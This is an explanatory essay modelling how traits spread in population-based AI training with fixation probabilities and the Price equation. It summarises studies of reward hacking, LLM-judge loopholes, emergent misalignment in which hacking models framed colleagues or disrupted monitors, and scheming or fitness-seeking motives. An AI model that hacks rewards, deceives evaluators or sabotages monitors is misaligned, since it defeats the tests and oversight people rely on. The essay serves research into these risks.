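| 0.9 | 12 | 416 | 0.6*μ* | 0.07*μ* |

The middle columns show how many separate times a trait must appear before it is more likely than not to have become fixed at least once. In a population of ten, twelve appearances are enough for a trait that lowers fitness by 10%. These appearances can occur in different runs. If a developer trains a hundred such populations, each starting with one carrier, the trait will spread to every member in about six of them.

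Increasing the population from ten members to forty makes the favoured trait become fixed two and a half times as often, because the trait appears more often and this outweighs the lower chance of fixation for each appearance. The harmful trait becomes fixed about a ninth as often. A larger population is therefore good protection against bad habits that lower the score, but it makes bad habits that raise the score more likely to become fixed.

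*Modeling Evolution Using the Probability of Fixation* (McCandlish and Stoltzfus, 2014) explains that the odds of one trait rather than another being the next to fix are the ratio of their rates of appearance multiplied by the ratio of their fixation probabilities. Doubling how often a trait appears therefore raises these odds as much as doubling its chance of fixing, a conclusion that many earlier evolutionary biologists rejected. Suppose that, in a population of ten, training produces a neutral trick three times as often as it produces a skill with a 10% advantage. The trick is then about twice as likely to be the next to fix, even though selection favours the skill.

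The formula requires new carriers to be rare. Ewens (2006) shows in *Mathematical Population Genetics* that when a single neutral mutation reaches fixation under Wright–Fisher copying, it takes about twice as many generations as there are gene copies. For ten models that is about twenty generations, so new carriers would have to appear much less often than once every twenty generations. *First Steps Towards a Runtime Comparison of Natural and Artificial Evolution* (2015) introduced a related regime, with strong selection and weak mutation, to the study of evolutionary algorithms. In that regime, the whole population can be treated as one current design, and each new variant either replaces it or is discarded.

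If a neutral trait appears once per hundred generations in a population of ten, it would take a thousand generations on average to fix. Few training runs last that long, so a trait that becomes universal within a single run must usually have been present from the start, have a large advantage, or appear so often that several lines of carriers exist at once.

### How well this fits model training

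The length of a run limits drift more than it limits strong selection. In the Moran model, a neutral trait that spreads from one carrier to fixation takes an average of *N*(*N* − 1) copying steps, according to Traulsen and Hauert's formulas. This comes to 56 steps for eight members, 90 for ten and 1,560 for forty, or 39 per member. The eight-model puzzle run by Xu and colleagues had 82 replacements, so it was long enough for drift to make a trait universal. Strong selection works faster. In the ten-model example, the cheating trick needed only five rounds.

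The Moran process also differs from population-based training in that it deletes models at random. Truncation selection overwrites only low scorers, so a model that reliably scores near the top will not be overwritten, whereas the Moran process could delete it at the next step. The chance of takeover for an exploit that reliably raises the score by a large amount can therefore be much higher than 1 − 1/*r*. The formulas are more useful for traits with small effects, because noise and a model's other traits then largely determine whether the model survives.

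A trait's advantage also changes during training. A trick may help a lot early on, when honest models fail most tasks, and hardly at all once honest models can solve them. Kimura analysed an advantage that varies randomly from one generation to the next. In one example, the variance of the advantage is ten times its mean, and 1% of a very large population starts with the trait. Although the trait is favoured on average, it has only about a 3% chance of fixation, whereas fixation would be almost certain if the advantage were steady.

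The advantage can also depend on how common the trait is. In a population of game-playing agents, a bluff may work only while few opponents use it. Traulsen and Hauert's general formula covers this case because its ratio of losses to gains can change with *j*. If selection always favours whichever type is rarer, the two types coexist, and the expected time until one of them fixes grows exponentially with the size of the population, so fixation would practically never happen in a large enough population.

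Copies are also imperfect because training continues after copying. *The effects of low-impact mutations in digital organisms* shows how imperfect copying can keep a trait from becoming fixed. The study used Avida, a system in which small programs copy themselves with errors and earn large bonuses for performing logic operations. Still, no operation became universal. Those that evolved ended up in an average of 84.5% of programs at 0.85 mutations per program per generation, and 90% at 0.5 mutations. The researchers attribute the shortfall to mutations that kept breaking the operations in some copies.

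If training can remove a trait as well as create it, fixation is temporary, and the share of time the population spends with the trait is a better measure. Traulsen and Hauert show that the chance of a lone non-carrier taking over a population of carriers is *r*⁻⁽ᴺ⁻¹⁾ times the chance of the reverse. If both changes are rare and equally frequent, a trait that raises fitness by 10% will be universal in a population of ten about 70% of the time, and one that lowers fitness by 10% about 28% of the time. With forty members, the figures are 98% and 2%. But if training creates the harmful trait four times as often as it removes it, a population of ten will have it 61% of the time.

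Many traits are also matters of degree. DeepSeek-R1-Zero exploited Thaman's tasks 13.9% of the time, so whether it counts as a carrier depends on the threshold. Such traits may have no moment of fixation. The Price equation works for any measurable quantity, so using it to follow the average rate of cheating is more informative.

The most serious mismatch is in how carriers arise. In biology, mutations are mostly rare accidents. Harris contrasts them with the large, directed changes that AI systems would make when designing their successors. Gradient training is also directed, so models that train against the same faulty grader may all learn the same exploit at about the same time, without one carrier's copies taking over the population.

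Intermediate cases are probably common. If half of a population of ten has learned a trait that lowers fitness by 10%, the trait's chance of fixation is 37%, compared with 6% if it starts in a single carrier. If training can add the trait but never remove it, the trait is certain to become fixed eventually, whatever the population size. Ewens makes the equivalent point about one-way mutation, under which the original type must eventually disappear.

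Developers could separate the two routes by training a second population from the same starting weights with copying turned off. If all eight models learn to cheat in both populations, copying was not needed. If only one model cheats without copying but all eight cheat with it, copying probably spread the trait. One such comparison would not show that cheating raised the score, because a neutral trait that starts in one of eight models takes over by drift in about one run in eight.

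## Chance versus score in population-based training

The formulas for a rare trait depend on how much the trait raises the rate at which a model is copied and how much that rate varies by chance. In population-based training, both can be calculated from the copying rule, but no published study seems to have done so. The figures below come from a new calculation, which assumes that scores follow a normal distribution and that all workers compare and copy at the same moment, in rounds.

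### From a better score to more copies

Selection intensity is the number of standard deviations by which a round raises the mean score. *Hybrid Evolutionary Computation for Continuous Optimization* (2013) notes that this measure suits only methods with distinct generations, which is why the calculation needs rounds.

If scores are normally distributed, truncation selection and the binary tournament raise the population's mean score by about the same amount, 0.56 standard deviations. Truncation selection replaces the bottom fifth of models, which average 1.40 standard deviations below the mean, with copies of the top fifth, which average 1.40 above it. This raises the mean by 0.2 × 2.80, or 0.56. In the binary tournament, each place goes to the better of two random models, which averages 1/√π, or about 0.56, standard deviations above the mean.

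Now suppose a trait raises the score by *δ* standard deviations. Under truncation, a small shift moves a fraction 0.28*δ* of carriers out of the bottom fifth and another 0.28*δ* into the top fifth. Each of these moves is worth one extra copy on average, so

*s* ≈ 0.56*δ*.

The tournament gives the same result. If scores have a standard deviation of ten points, a trick that adds one point to the score has *δ* = 0.1 and a selection coefficient of about 0.056.

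### How much each rule leaves to chance

The two rules cause different amounts of drift. To measure drift alone, suppose all the models are equally good and their scores are random noise, redrawn each round. Let *v* be the variance in the number of copies a model leaves, counting the model itself if it stays in place.

Under truncation, a fifth of the models leave no copies, three fifths leave exactly one, and the remaining fifth leave two on average, which makes *v* about 0.6. In the tournament, several workers may copy the same model, whether its own worker keeps or overwrites it, and *v* is 1.0. About 37% of models leave no copies in a tournament round, compared with 20% under truncation, so a trait carried by only one model is nearly twice as likely to disappear in its first round under the tournament. Motoki found in *Calculating the Expected Loss of Diversity of Selection Schemes* that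 an earlier estimate had greatly understated how many members an ordinary tournament leaves without copies.

The effective population size is roughly *N*/*v*, so forty models behave like 67 under truncation and like 40 in the tournament. Putting *v* into Kimura's formula gives a single carrier's chance of fixation,

*u* = (1 − e⁻²ˢᐟᵛ) / (1 − e⁻²ᴺˢᐟᵛ),

and the expected number of rounds until every model descends from one ancestor is about 2*N*/*v*. For forty models, that is roughly 130 rounds under truncation and 80 in the tournament.

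| Effect on score, *δ* | Truncation, *N* = 10 | Tournament, *N* = 10 | Truncation, *N* = 40 | Tournament, *N* = 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.32 | 0.23 | 0.31 | 0.20 |
| 0.1 | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.11 |
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.025 | 0.025 |
| −0.1 | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.0001 | 0.001 |

With forty models, a trait that raises a model's score by a tenth of a standard deviation is about seven times as likely as a neutral one to take over under truncation, and about four times as likely in the tournament. Under either rule, the trait still fails to take over in more than 80% of cases.

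Two comparisons support these approximations. In the Moran model, *v* is about 2 per generation, and for ten members and a 10% advantage the formula gives a fixation probability of 0.151, close to the exact 0.148. The estimate of the time to a common ancestor also agrees with experiments in *Analysis of selection noise in genetic algorithms* (Gulayeva, Borrego-Díaz and Sancho-Caparrini, 2025). These experiments used genetic algorithms, which improve candidate solutions by repeatedly copying and altering them. With alteration switched off and every candidate given the same fitness, they measured how many rounds a population of 100 took to become identical.

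When each place drew its parent at random from the whole population (*v* ≈ 1), this took 205 rounds on average; the formula predicts 200. When every candidate instead entered exactly two tournaments (*v* ≈ 0.5), it took 396 rounds; the formula predicts 400. Under the first rule, doubling the population roughly doubled the time.

The same arithmetic applies to the model family trees in Jaderberg and colleagues' work. Their image experiment had 45 models and up to 200 rounds of copying. If truncation selection acted on scores that were pure noise, the population would take about 150 rounds on average to descend from a single ancestor, and about four runs in five would get there within 200. Chance alone could therefore have left a single founder in that experiment.

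### Noise in the scores

What counts in *δ* is the standard deviation of measured scores, which includes measurement error. If a trait adds *a* points, the models' true scores have variance *V*, and the evaluation adds noise with variance *E*, then

*δ* = *a* / √(*V* + *E*).

If the noise is as large as the true differences between models, *δ* falls by 29%. Miller and Goldberg's *Genetic Algorithms, Tournament Selection, and the Effects of Noise* models this weakening for tournaments of any size. Their model accurately predicted how quickly a simple test population converged.

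Noise in the scores varies widely between systems. Jaderberg and colleagues scored game-playing agents on ten episodes, while Doulazmi and colleagues used 512, which makes the random error about seven times smaller. Language models take a lot of compute to test, and Xu and colleagues used validation sets of 55 to 512 tasks, with two attempts at each. If the attempts are independent, the standard error is at most 4.8 percentage points for the smallest set and 1.6 for the largest.

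Copying also changes *δ* by making the models more alike. When Xu and colleagues trained eight nine-billion-parameter models separately on a mixture of mathematics, programming and other tasks, the models' average test scores had a standard deviation of 3.4 points. With copying, it was 0.6. Suppose a cheat adds one point to a model's score and evaluation noise has a standard deviation of 1.6 points. The cheat's *δ* is then about 0.27 among the separately trained models and 0.59 among those trained with copying. Without the noise, it would rise from 0.29 to 1.7. A cheat too small to matter early in a run could therefore spread later, once the models differ less in real ability.

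Noise has a different effect under the smoother, exponential rule of *Two-Time-Scale Learning Dynamics*. Rattray and Shapiro, in *Noisy Fitness Evaluation in Genetic Algorithms and the Dynamics of Learning*, analysed a general version with weights exp(*βF*), where *F* is the measured score and *β* sets the strength of selection. In an infinite population, normally distributed noise has no effect at all, because overestimates and underestimates cancel out. In a finite population, noise makes sampling less accurate, so the population loses variety faster and improves less. When selection is weak, a larger population compensates exactly:

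*N* = *N*₀ exp(*β*²*E*),

where *N*₀ is the size that would do as well without noise. If *β*√*E* is 0.5, for example, 51 models with noisy scores do as well as 40 with exact ones.

*Two-Time-Scale Learning Dynamics* proves that, with enough selection pressure, the population's average hyperparameters move towards the fittest values at an exponential rate. The proof takes the number of networks to infinity, which removes drift, so the result is not guaranteed for a population of eight or forty.

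### Luck that lasts

The luck described so far changes each round, so an agent that wins by chance soon loses its advantage. Luck lasts longer when an agent happens to find a good strategy early, because the agent keeps that strategy in its weights and its copies inherit it.

As an extreme case, suppose that each of forty models gets its luck once, before the first round, and its copies inherit that luck unchanged. Under truncation, the luckiest model always survives. Its copies increase on average from one to two, four and then eight, which fills the top fifth, and after that by eight each round. All forty models descend from it after about seven rounds, compared with 130 rounds under fresh noise.

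A neutral trait's chance of fixation is still one in forty, but selection now favours small advantages much less reliably. Fixation depends on whether the carrier has the highest score at the start. For small *δ*, the probability of this is about (1 + 2.16*δ*)/40, where 2.16 is the average number of standard deviations by which the best of forty normal draws exceeds the mean. At *δ* = 0.1 the chance is 0.03, barely above the neutral 0.025 and far below the 0.17 under fresh noise. Under fresh noise, a small advantage has many rounds to affect the result, whereas lasting luck determines it almost at once. A population that converges quickly therefore may not have found the best traits.

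Real training lies between these extremes, because the effects of luck partly persist and further training keeps changing the scores. Strong selection also does not always shorten family trees. *Genealogical transition in the noisy N-Branching Random Walk* (2023) studies a mathematical model in which offspring start from their parent's score and selection is noisy. In this model, once selection is strong enough, strengthening it further increases genetic diversity.

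A high score can also be a poor guide to later performance. Doulazmi and colleagues call this problem greediness and trace part of it to the learning rate, the hyperparameter that sets the size of each training update. Lowering the learning rate often improves the score immediately by fine-tuning what the agent already does, but it leaves the agent less able to discover something better. Agents with higher learning rates then lose the next comparison and are replaced. In one run with a simulated humanoid, the population stopped improving after 340 million of three billion steps.

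Across seven repetitions, random search had overtaken population-based training on four of five simulated robots, including Walker2D, after a billion steps. Each score came from 512 test episodes, so measurement error is an unlikely cause. Copying less often helped. Doulazmi and colleagues tried copying every 1, 10, 25 and 50 million steps, and the longest interval worked best for the humanoid, while 25 million worked best for the HalfCheetah robot. A longer interval would also change which harmful traits can spread. A shortcut that raises the score quickly but prevents later learning has a positive *δ* if the next comparison comes soon and a negative one if it comes late.

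### Requiring a clear difference before copying

Under the t-test rule, at the usual 5% significance level, an agent would overwrite an equally good one only 2.5% of the time, compared with 50% in the binary tournament.

If we treat the test's estimate of the noise as exact, selection intensity falls from 0.56 to about 0.08 and *v* from 1.0 to about 0.05. The rule therefore weakens selection about sevenfold but drift about eighteenfold. In a population of forty, a trait with *δ* = 0.1 has a 26% chance of taking over under this rule, compared with 11% in the tournament. But drift alone would need about 1,500 rounds to produce a common ancestor, far more than most runs contain. In a short run, the main effect of the test is that traits with small effects, good or bad, hardly spread.

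The test removes only fresh noise. An agent whose luck lasts really does score higher in episode after episode, so it passes.

Xu and colleagues guard against noise by requiring a minimum gap in scores, which is four points when the best model scores 80%. On their 229 validation puzzles, the standard error is at most about two points. With noise of that size, the best and worst of eight equally good models would differ by 5.7 points on average, so chance alone would often produce a difference larger than the minimum. The actual noise is probably smaller, because a model will solve some puzzles on every attempt and fail others every time. Even so, some of the run's 82 replacements may have been due to luck. Crashes are another source of chance, because the system forces a replacement or a change of hyperparameters after a crash, whatever the model's score.

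### The winner's curse

The model with the highest measured score is usually not as good as it looks, because a model is more likely to come first when its error happens to be favourable. Statisticians call this the winner's curse. If forty models are equally good, the top one will still appear 2.16 standard deviations better than average. More generally, for normally distributed scores and noise,

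expected true lead = measured lead × *V*/(*V* + *E*).

If half of the variance is noise, a model that appears six points above average is really about three points above it.

Xu and colleagues' results fit this pattern. In their eight-model puzzle run, the highest single test score of any model was 79.4%, while the model that did best on validation averaged 78.1% on the test set over the last fifth of training. The gap of 1.3 points would be an ordinary error on a test set of 998 puzzles with one attempt at each. Noise may not explain the whole gap, though, because the two figures cover different periods.

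A lucky score matters for longer when the system doesn't measure again. Jaderberg and colleagues' algorithm evaluates each new copy, so the copy doesn't inherit its parent's lucky score. Xu and colleagues keep old checkpoints with their original scores, so a checkpoint that had one very lucky evaluation can remain available for copying long afterwards.

Such an archive could also favour traits that make scores more erratic without raising them. Under truncation, an erratic model reaches the top fifth more often but falls into the bottom fifth equally often, so it gains nothing on average. An archive gives it an advantage by keeping its high-scoring checkpoints regardless of its low scores. Retesting old checkpoints before copying them would remove most of this advantage.

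### What the population-size experiments show

Jaderberg and colleagues tested population sizes from 10 to 80 on four Atari games, using truncation selection. They ran each combination three times and averaged the best agent's score from each run. Each table cell gives the score without copying, then the score with population-based training.

| Game | *N* = 10 | *N* = 20 | *N* = 40 | *N* = 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
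| Amidar | 1,742 / 1,511 | 1,645 / 2,454 | 1,947 / 2,752 | 2,055 / 3,018 |
| Gravitar | 3,970 / 4,110 | 3,884 / 4,202 | 4,018 / 4,481 | 4,279 / 5,386 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 5,635 / 5,509 | 5,280 / 5,714 | 6,177 / 8,124 | 6,506 / 9,001 |
| Enduro | 1,838 / 1,958 | 1,881 / 2,213 | 2,079 / 2,228 | 2,166 / 2,292 |

With ten agents, copying helped on two games and hurt on the other two. With twenty or more, it helped on all four. Jaderberg and colleagues explain that a greedy method can get stuck when the population is too small to stay diverse. That fits the theory, but the experiment did not separate the effect of weaker drift from other benefits of a larger population. A population of eighty uses eight times as much computing power as one of ten and tries more hyperparameters. Even without copying, the best of eighty agents should beat the best of ten, and the baseline did rise on every game.

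Three repetitions can reveal only large differences. On Amidar with ten agents, scores varied by ±174 without copying and ±400 with it. If these are standard deviations, the 231-point deficit with copying is smaller than its standard error of about 250, so copying may not have lowered scores. With eighty agents, copying led by 963 points, nearly six times the standard error, which is hard to attribute to chance even with three runs.

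Xu and colleagues compared one run of eight language models with one run of sixteen. The best single test result rose from 79.4% to 81.0%. The larger run had about twice as many chances at a lucky result, but if noise were the only factor, those extra chances would add only about 0.3 points. The remaining 1.3 points or so could come from a real benefit of the larger population or from variation between runs.

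It is also hard to tell from a single run why a trait spread. In the eight-model run that began with poor settings, the median evaluation temperature fell from 0.1 to 0.057. This setting controls how much randomness a model uses when answering test questions and has no effect on training. Lower randomness may have raised scores, or the lower setting may have belonged to models that won for other reasons. In the same run, an upper limit on the size of training updates doubled, even though six of the eight models ended up using a training objective that ignores it.

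Counting takeovers requires even more runs. If an unwanted trait fails to take over in three runs out of three, its true takeover rate could be as high as 63%, at the 95% confidence level. With forty models under truncation and one initial carrier per run, a helpful trait with *δ* = 0.1 would fail in all three runs 57% of the time, and a neutral trait 93% of the time. Sixty runs for each trait would produce about ten takeovers by the helpful trait and one or two by the neutral one.

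## How a trait spreads along with a high score

The fixation formulas describe a single trait with a known effect on how often a model is copied. But copying a real model spreads all of its traits, whether or not they helped it get selected.

### Deriving the Price equation

The Price equation, stated earlier without proof, describes this exactly. The symbols are the same as before, except that *z* can now be any quantity, such as how often a model cheats, and *z′* is the average of *z* among the model's successors after training. Bars mark population averages.

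To find the new average, weight each parent by its number of successors:

new average = mean of (*f*/*f̄*)*z′*.

Now write *z′* as *z* + (*z′* − *z*) and subtract the old average:

change = [mean of (*f*/*f̄*)*z* − *z̄*] + mean of (*f*/*f̄*)(*z′* − *z*).

The mean of *f*/*f̄* is 1. The bracket is therefore the mean of a product minus the product of the means, which is the definition of a covariance:

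change = Cov(*f*/*f̄*, *z*) + mean of (*f*/*f̄*)(*z′* − *z*).

The covariance is again the effect of selection, and the mutation term is now the effect of training within each lineage. The mutation term weights each lineage's change by its number of surviving copies, which is zero for a model that is about to be overwritten.

The derivation makes no assumption about why some models leave more successors, so the equation holds for any copying rule. But it is an accounting identity, so using it to make predictions requires values for its terms.

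Harris uses the equation to prove a result of Ronald Fisher's by setting the trait to fitness. The covariance term then becomes Var(*f*)/*f̄*, which is never negative, so average fitness cannot fall if copies are perfect. If copies differ from their parents, average fitness can fall, because the second term can be negative and outweigh the first.

### Four models and two traits

Suppose a population has four models, and a copy of the best one, A, replaces the worst, D. Then all four train until the next comparison. The grader rewards cheating, but flattery doesn't affect the score.

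| Model | Score | Cheating | Flattery | Successors | Cheating after training | Flattery after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 40% | 60% | 2 | 50% | 50% |
| B | 70 | 10% | 20% | 1 | 20% | 20% |
| C | 65 | 10% | 20% | 1 | 20% | 10% |
| D | 60 | 0% | 20% | 0 | – | – |

The average cheating rate starts at 15%. Weighting each model by its number of successors gives (2 × 40 + 10 + 10)/4 = 25%, so selection adds 10 points. Training adds another 10 points, bringing the average to 35%.

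Average flattery starts at 30%. Selection raises it to (2 × 60 + 20 + 20)/4 = 40%, again a gain of 10 points. Training then lowers it by 7.5 points, to 32.5%.

Selection increased cheating and flattery by the same amount, although only cheating raised the score. A covariance cannot distinguish a trait that raises the score from one that merely occurs in the same model. Biologists usually separate them by regressing fitness on several traits at once, but eight or forty models are too few for dozens of traits. Researchers can test models more directly by fine-tuning a copy of A until it stops flattering, checking that it still cheats as often, and scoring it again. If the score stays at 80, flattery did not contribute to it.

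Some deceptive traits directly raise a model's score. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) reports that models trained on an imperfect stand-in for human judgement learned to persuade evaluators even when the models were wrong. The researchers then trained models on a perfect reward, which counted only correct answers or programs that passed every test, and had people evaluate 160 questions. The side effects were smaller. On the question-answering task, the explanations were generally unconvincing, and evaluators tended to choose "unsure". Persuasiveness could raise the score only under the first reward.

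A passenger trait, which has no effect on the score, can look important in a small population because its correlation with the score is rarely zero. Among *N* models, the typical size of this chance correlation is 1/√(*N* − 1), which is 0.38 for eight models and 0.16 for forty. Selection acts on it just as it would if the trait affected the score.

### Hitchhiking in genes and in weights

The term "hitchhiking" comes from genetics, where John Maynard Smith and John Haigh worked out the mathematics of the effect in 1974. Genes sit in a row on a chromosome, so a useful mutation appears next to particular versions of the neighbouring genes. As the mutation spreads, those versions spread with it.

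In sexual species recombination limits this. Parents' chromosomes exchange segments, and each exchange can put the useful mutation next to different neighbours. Suppose an exchange separates two genes with probability *c* per generation, and the useful mutation has advantage *s*. By the time the mutation has taken over a population of *N* chromosomes, the share that still carries its original neighbour is roughly

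*N*^(−*c*/*s*).

If there are a thousand chromosomes and the useful mutation gives a 10% advantage, a close neighbour with *c* = 0.001 ends up on 93% of them. At *c* = 0.01 the figure is 50%, and at *c* = 0.1 it is 0.1%. Hitchhiking among genes is therefore confined to a short stretch around the useful mutation.

Ordinary population-based training has no recombination. The exploit step copies every weight, so *c* is zero and the whole model is one stretch. The closest exception is the coding population of Creus Castanyer and colleagues, in which some offspring combine the weights of two parents. Even combining weights may not separate two traits cleanly, because a network can use the same weights for many behaviours.

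Further training can separate a passenger trait from the high score it spread with, but this takes time. Suppose training removes the trait from 2% of the models that carry it in each round. If the winner takes over in five rounds, as in the ten-model example, about 90% of its descendants will still have the trait, compared with about half if a model takes over by drift in 33 rounds.

Hitchhiking leaves a neutral trait's chance of taking over at 1/*N*, since each model is equally likely to find the winning strategy. But it makes the takeover much faster and protects traits that selection would otherwise remove. In the earlier calculation for forty models under truncation selection, a trait that lowers the score by a tenth of a standard deviation took over in about one in ten thousand runs when luck was redrawn each round, compared with about one in fifty when models inherited their luck.

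If learning to cheat tends to produce another trait, the two will appear together in run after run, and selection for cheating will also select for that trait. Suppose cheating models frame a colleague in 40% of tests and other models do so in 10%. If scores depend only on cheating, every rise of ten percentage points in the share of cheating models raises the average rate of framing by three percentage points. The size of this effect in practice depends on how strongly the traits are linked.

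### Does cheating bring other misbehaviour with it?

The best-known evidence for such a link comes from an Anthropic paper, *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid et al., November 2025). Emergent misalignment is broad misbehaviour that appears after training on something narrow. The researchers gave a language model knowledge of some reward hacks, either in its prompt or by training it on invented documents that described them. They then trained it by reinforcement learning on coding tasks from Anthropic's real training environments, where the hacks worked. Models that learned to hack went on to misbehave in tests that had nothing to do with getting code to pass. Training on the documents alone did not have this effect.

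Outsiders could not check this directly, because the model and the environments are private. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026) reports a repeat of the experiment at the UK AI Security Institute with open models. The experiment used two sizes each of Olmo 3 and GPT-OSS, and programming problems with three working hacks. One hack ends the program early with a code that signals success. In the prompted version, the system prompt described the hacks and told the model not to use them. In the document version, the model first trained on about 70,000 synthetic news articles, papers and blog posts about the hacks, and the prompt did not mention them. Control runs had the same training with the hacks disabled.

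In the prompted version, all four models learned to hack under most settings. Of the two Olmo and two GPT-OSS models, only the Olmo models learned to hack in the document version. The table gives rates of misaligned behaviour for some of the most misaligned prompted runs and for every document run that learned to hack.

| Source of the hacks | Model | Average of six tests | Framing a colleague | Disrupting a monitor |
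|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Olmo 7B | 4.0% | 18% | 1% |
| Prompt | Olmo 32B | 6.4% | 27% | 7% |
| Prompt | GPT-OSS 20B | 4.1% | 4% | 18% |
| Documents | Olmo 7B, run 1 | 12.8% | 65% | 4% |
| Documents | Olmo 7B, run 2 | 10.0% | 39% | 10% |
| Documents | Olmo 32B, run 1 | 6.3% | 25% | 9% |
| Documents | Olmo 32B, run 2 | 5.7% | 15% | 15% |

Most of this misalignment seems too narrow to call "broad". In the most misaligned of these runs, one of the six tests accounted for more than four fifths of the average, and two tests contributed nothing in any row. Golechha and colleagues describe the hacking as consistent and the misalignment as inconsistent.

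Some of their other results further weaken the link between learning to hack and misalignment. Contrary to Anthropic's finding, training on the documents made the two larger models more misaligned before any reinforcement learning, so not all of their misalignment came from learning to hack. The control runs of Olmo 7B also drifted a little towards misalignment, which makes that model's high figures harder to interpret. When the researchers accidentally combined the documents with the prompt, GPT-OSS 120B learned to hack but became significantly less misaligned on average.

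Models have also learned to hack without picking up other detectable bad traits. In one set of runs, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120B found many different hacks in varied coding environments, with no prompt or document describing them. Both went on to hack in some new environments, but neither behaved noticeably worse on Anthropic's six tests than before training. The documents and prompts in the other experiments may have taught models to associate hacking with other bad behaviour, but those experiments also differed in other ways.

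The link between cheating and other misbehaviour varies between models and between runs of the same model. The two document runs of Olmo 7B differed only in their random seed, yet one framed a colleague in 65% of trials and the other in 39%. Runs like these could easily belong to the same population, and if their coding scores were similar, chance would determine which framing rate the final models inherited.

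The penalty for straying from the starting model may matter too. In a pair of Olmo 7B runs with similar rates of hacking, the model trained with the higher penalty more often worked on an honest solution in its written reasoning and then submitted a hack anyway. Golechha and colleagues suspect that models trained this way have memorised the hack, which might explain why they generalise less, but they tested this on very few runs. If they are right, a setting that developers adjust for stability could also affect which other traits spread along with a hack.

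### Selection within a single run

The process above assumes that some model has already learned to cheat, which can happen through selection among that model's own answers. During reinforcement learning, a model answers each problem many times, and training makes the well-rewarded answers more likely. These answers are a short-lived population, and a loophole found by chance can spread through them without weights being copied between models.

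Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) measured this in *Which Loopholes Get Found?* by training a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, on mathematics problems with another language model as the judge. Such judges can mark meaningless answers as correct. One accepted a lone opening brace for 63% of problems and the words "Thought process:" for 61%.

A loophole can be reinforced only if the model produces it and the judge accepts it. Lyu and colleagues therefore multiply the two rates. With 256 answers per training step, a loophole's exposure is

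256 × (rate at which the model produces it) × (rate at which the judge accepts it),

the expected number of rewarded uses per step before training has changed anything. It resembles the rule from McCandlish and Stoltzfus that a trait's odds depend on how often it appears multiplied by its chance of succeeding.

The model almost never produced these strings on its own. They made up 19 of 174,760 sampled answers, and in runs without intervention the model exploited no loopholes in 300 steps. So the researchers planted 14 loopholes at different rates in a short round of fine-tuning, and recorded each one's exposure before reinforcement learning began. The model started exploiting a loophole in 12 of the 36 main runs. In all 12, the first loophole it exploited had the highest exposure. That loophole had the highest acceptance rate in only 6 of these runs, and the highest production rate in only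 2.

Six further runs each had just two planted loopholes, chosen so that one was more common and the judge accepted the other more often. Exposure again predicted the winner every time. In four of these runs, the loophole the judge accepted less often won, because the model produced it about four to six times as often as the other.

The difficulty of the problems mattered a great deal. The training method, GRPO, compares each answer with seven others to the same problem. If a share *q* of the eight earn a reward, each rewarded answer is reinforced in proportion to

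√(7(1 − *q*)/(8*q*)).

A loophole answer gets an advantage of 2.5 if it is the only rewarded answer in its group of eight, but only 0.5 if six of the eight are rewarded. Honest answers usually fail on hard problems, so a successful cheat there is often one of the few rewarded answers and gets a larger advantage. All the exploitation in the main runs occurred on hard problems. Loopholes on easy problems did not spread, even some with much higher exposures than some of the loopholes that spread on hard ones.

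Once most answers use the same loophole, they compete mainly with each other, and that loophole's acceptance rate becomes the standard to beat. A rarer loophole that the judge accepts more often can then overtake it. In three of the four runs just described, the other planted loophole did so before step 300. Where the early winner had already eliminated the alternative from the answers, it remained dominant. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* calls this pattern "rich-get-richer", meaning that what a model finally learns can depend on which strategies it happened to try first.

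A population adds another filter. Within a run, the model first learns to exploit a loophole it finds often. Selection between runs then favors the loophole that scores highest, even if only one model in eight found it. But the eight models cannot pool their early discoveries. In the main runs, the winning loopholes had collected between 234 and 804 rewards before they counted as exploited, and those rewards all went into one set of weights. A loophole that turns up occasionally in all eight models might never collect that many rewards in any of them.

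In several of Golechha and colleagues' longer runs, a model learned to hack, collapsed to almost no reward, and then learned to hack again more robustly. A model trained alone has time to recover, but in a population, a higher-scoring model would probably overwrite it if the two were compared during the collapse.

### Which motives does selection favour?

Anyone who reads the code can see a hack, but not the motive behind it. Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris developed the behavioral selection model to predict motives by treating them as traits under selection. Its unit of selection is the cognitive pattern, a computation inside an AI model that affects what the AI model does. A pattern gains influence when the behaviour it produces causes training to strengthen it, or causes developers to keep the AI model that contains it.

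To use the model, draw a diagram of cause and effect. Actions lead to passed tests and to approval, these lead to reward, and reward leads to influence over the released model. Then place a candidate motive on the diagram and ask whether a model that pursued it competently would end up being selected. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* sorts the motives that do best into three families:

- *Fitness-seekers* aim at being selected, or at something that directly causes it, such as reward.
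- *Schemers* aim at something that being selected makes possible, such as long-term power, and go after reward as a means to it.
- *Kludges* are bundles of narrower habits, such as hard-coding the answers to faulty tests, that together earn a high score.

All three can earn the same scores in training. They differ in their priors, the model's term for everything else that makes a pattern easy or hard for training to produce. One general goal may be easier to learn than a hundred special habits, since every task reinforces it, but habits work faster because they need no reasoning about reward. Redwood Research also gives a reason to expect training to disfavor schemers. A schemer needs the extra reasoning that reward is worth having only as long as it serves the larger aim. If training never requires that condition, the model may lose it and become an ordinary fitness-seeker.

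These are informal arguments, and they point in different directions. *Physics of RL* puts one of them into equations. It asks when training will favour a model that reasons about how to get reward over one that simply learns each task. Let *p* be the probability that the model reasons about reward on a given attempt, *a* its average reward when it does, and *b* its average reward when it doesn't. Expected reward is then

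*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*.

Treat *p* as a quantity that gradient training adjusts through its log-odds. The push on those log-odds is the slope of expected reward,

*p*(1 − *p*)(*a* − *b*),

and this is also the covariance between reasoning about reward and receiving it, the same quantity as in the Price equation. The size of the advantage is only one factor. If *p* is one in a thousand, *a* is 0.8 and *b* is 0.5, the push is 0.0003.

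Meanwhile, the model also improves at the task by ordinary means, and it practises that skill on 999 of every 1,000 attempts. The same calculation for *b* gives a push of about 0.25, roughly 800 times larger. The ordinary skill can therefore catch up long before reasoning about reward becomes common, leaving no advantage to select.

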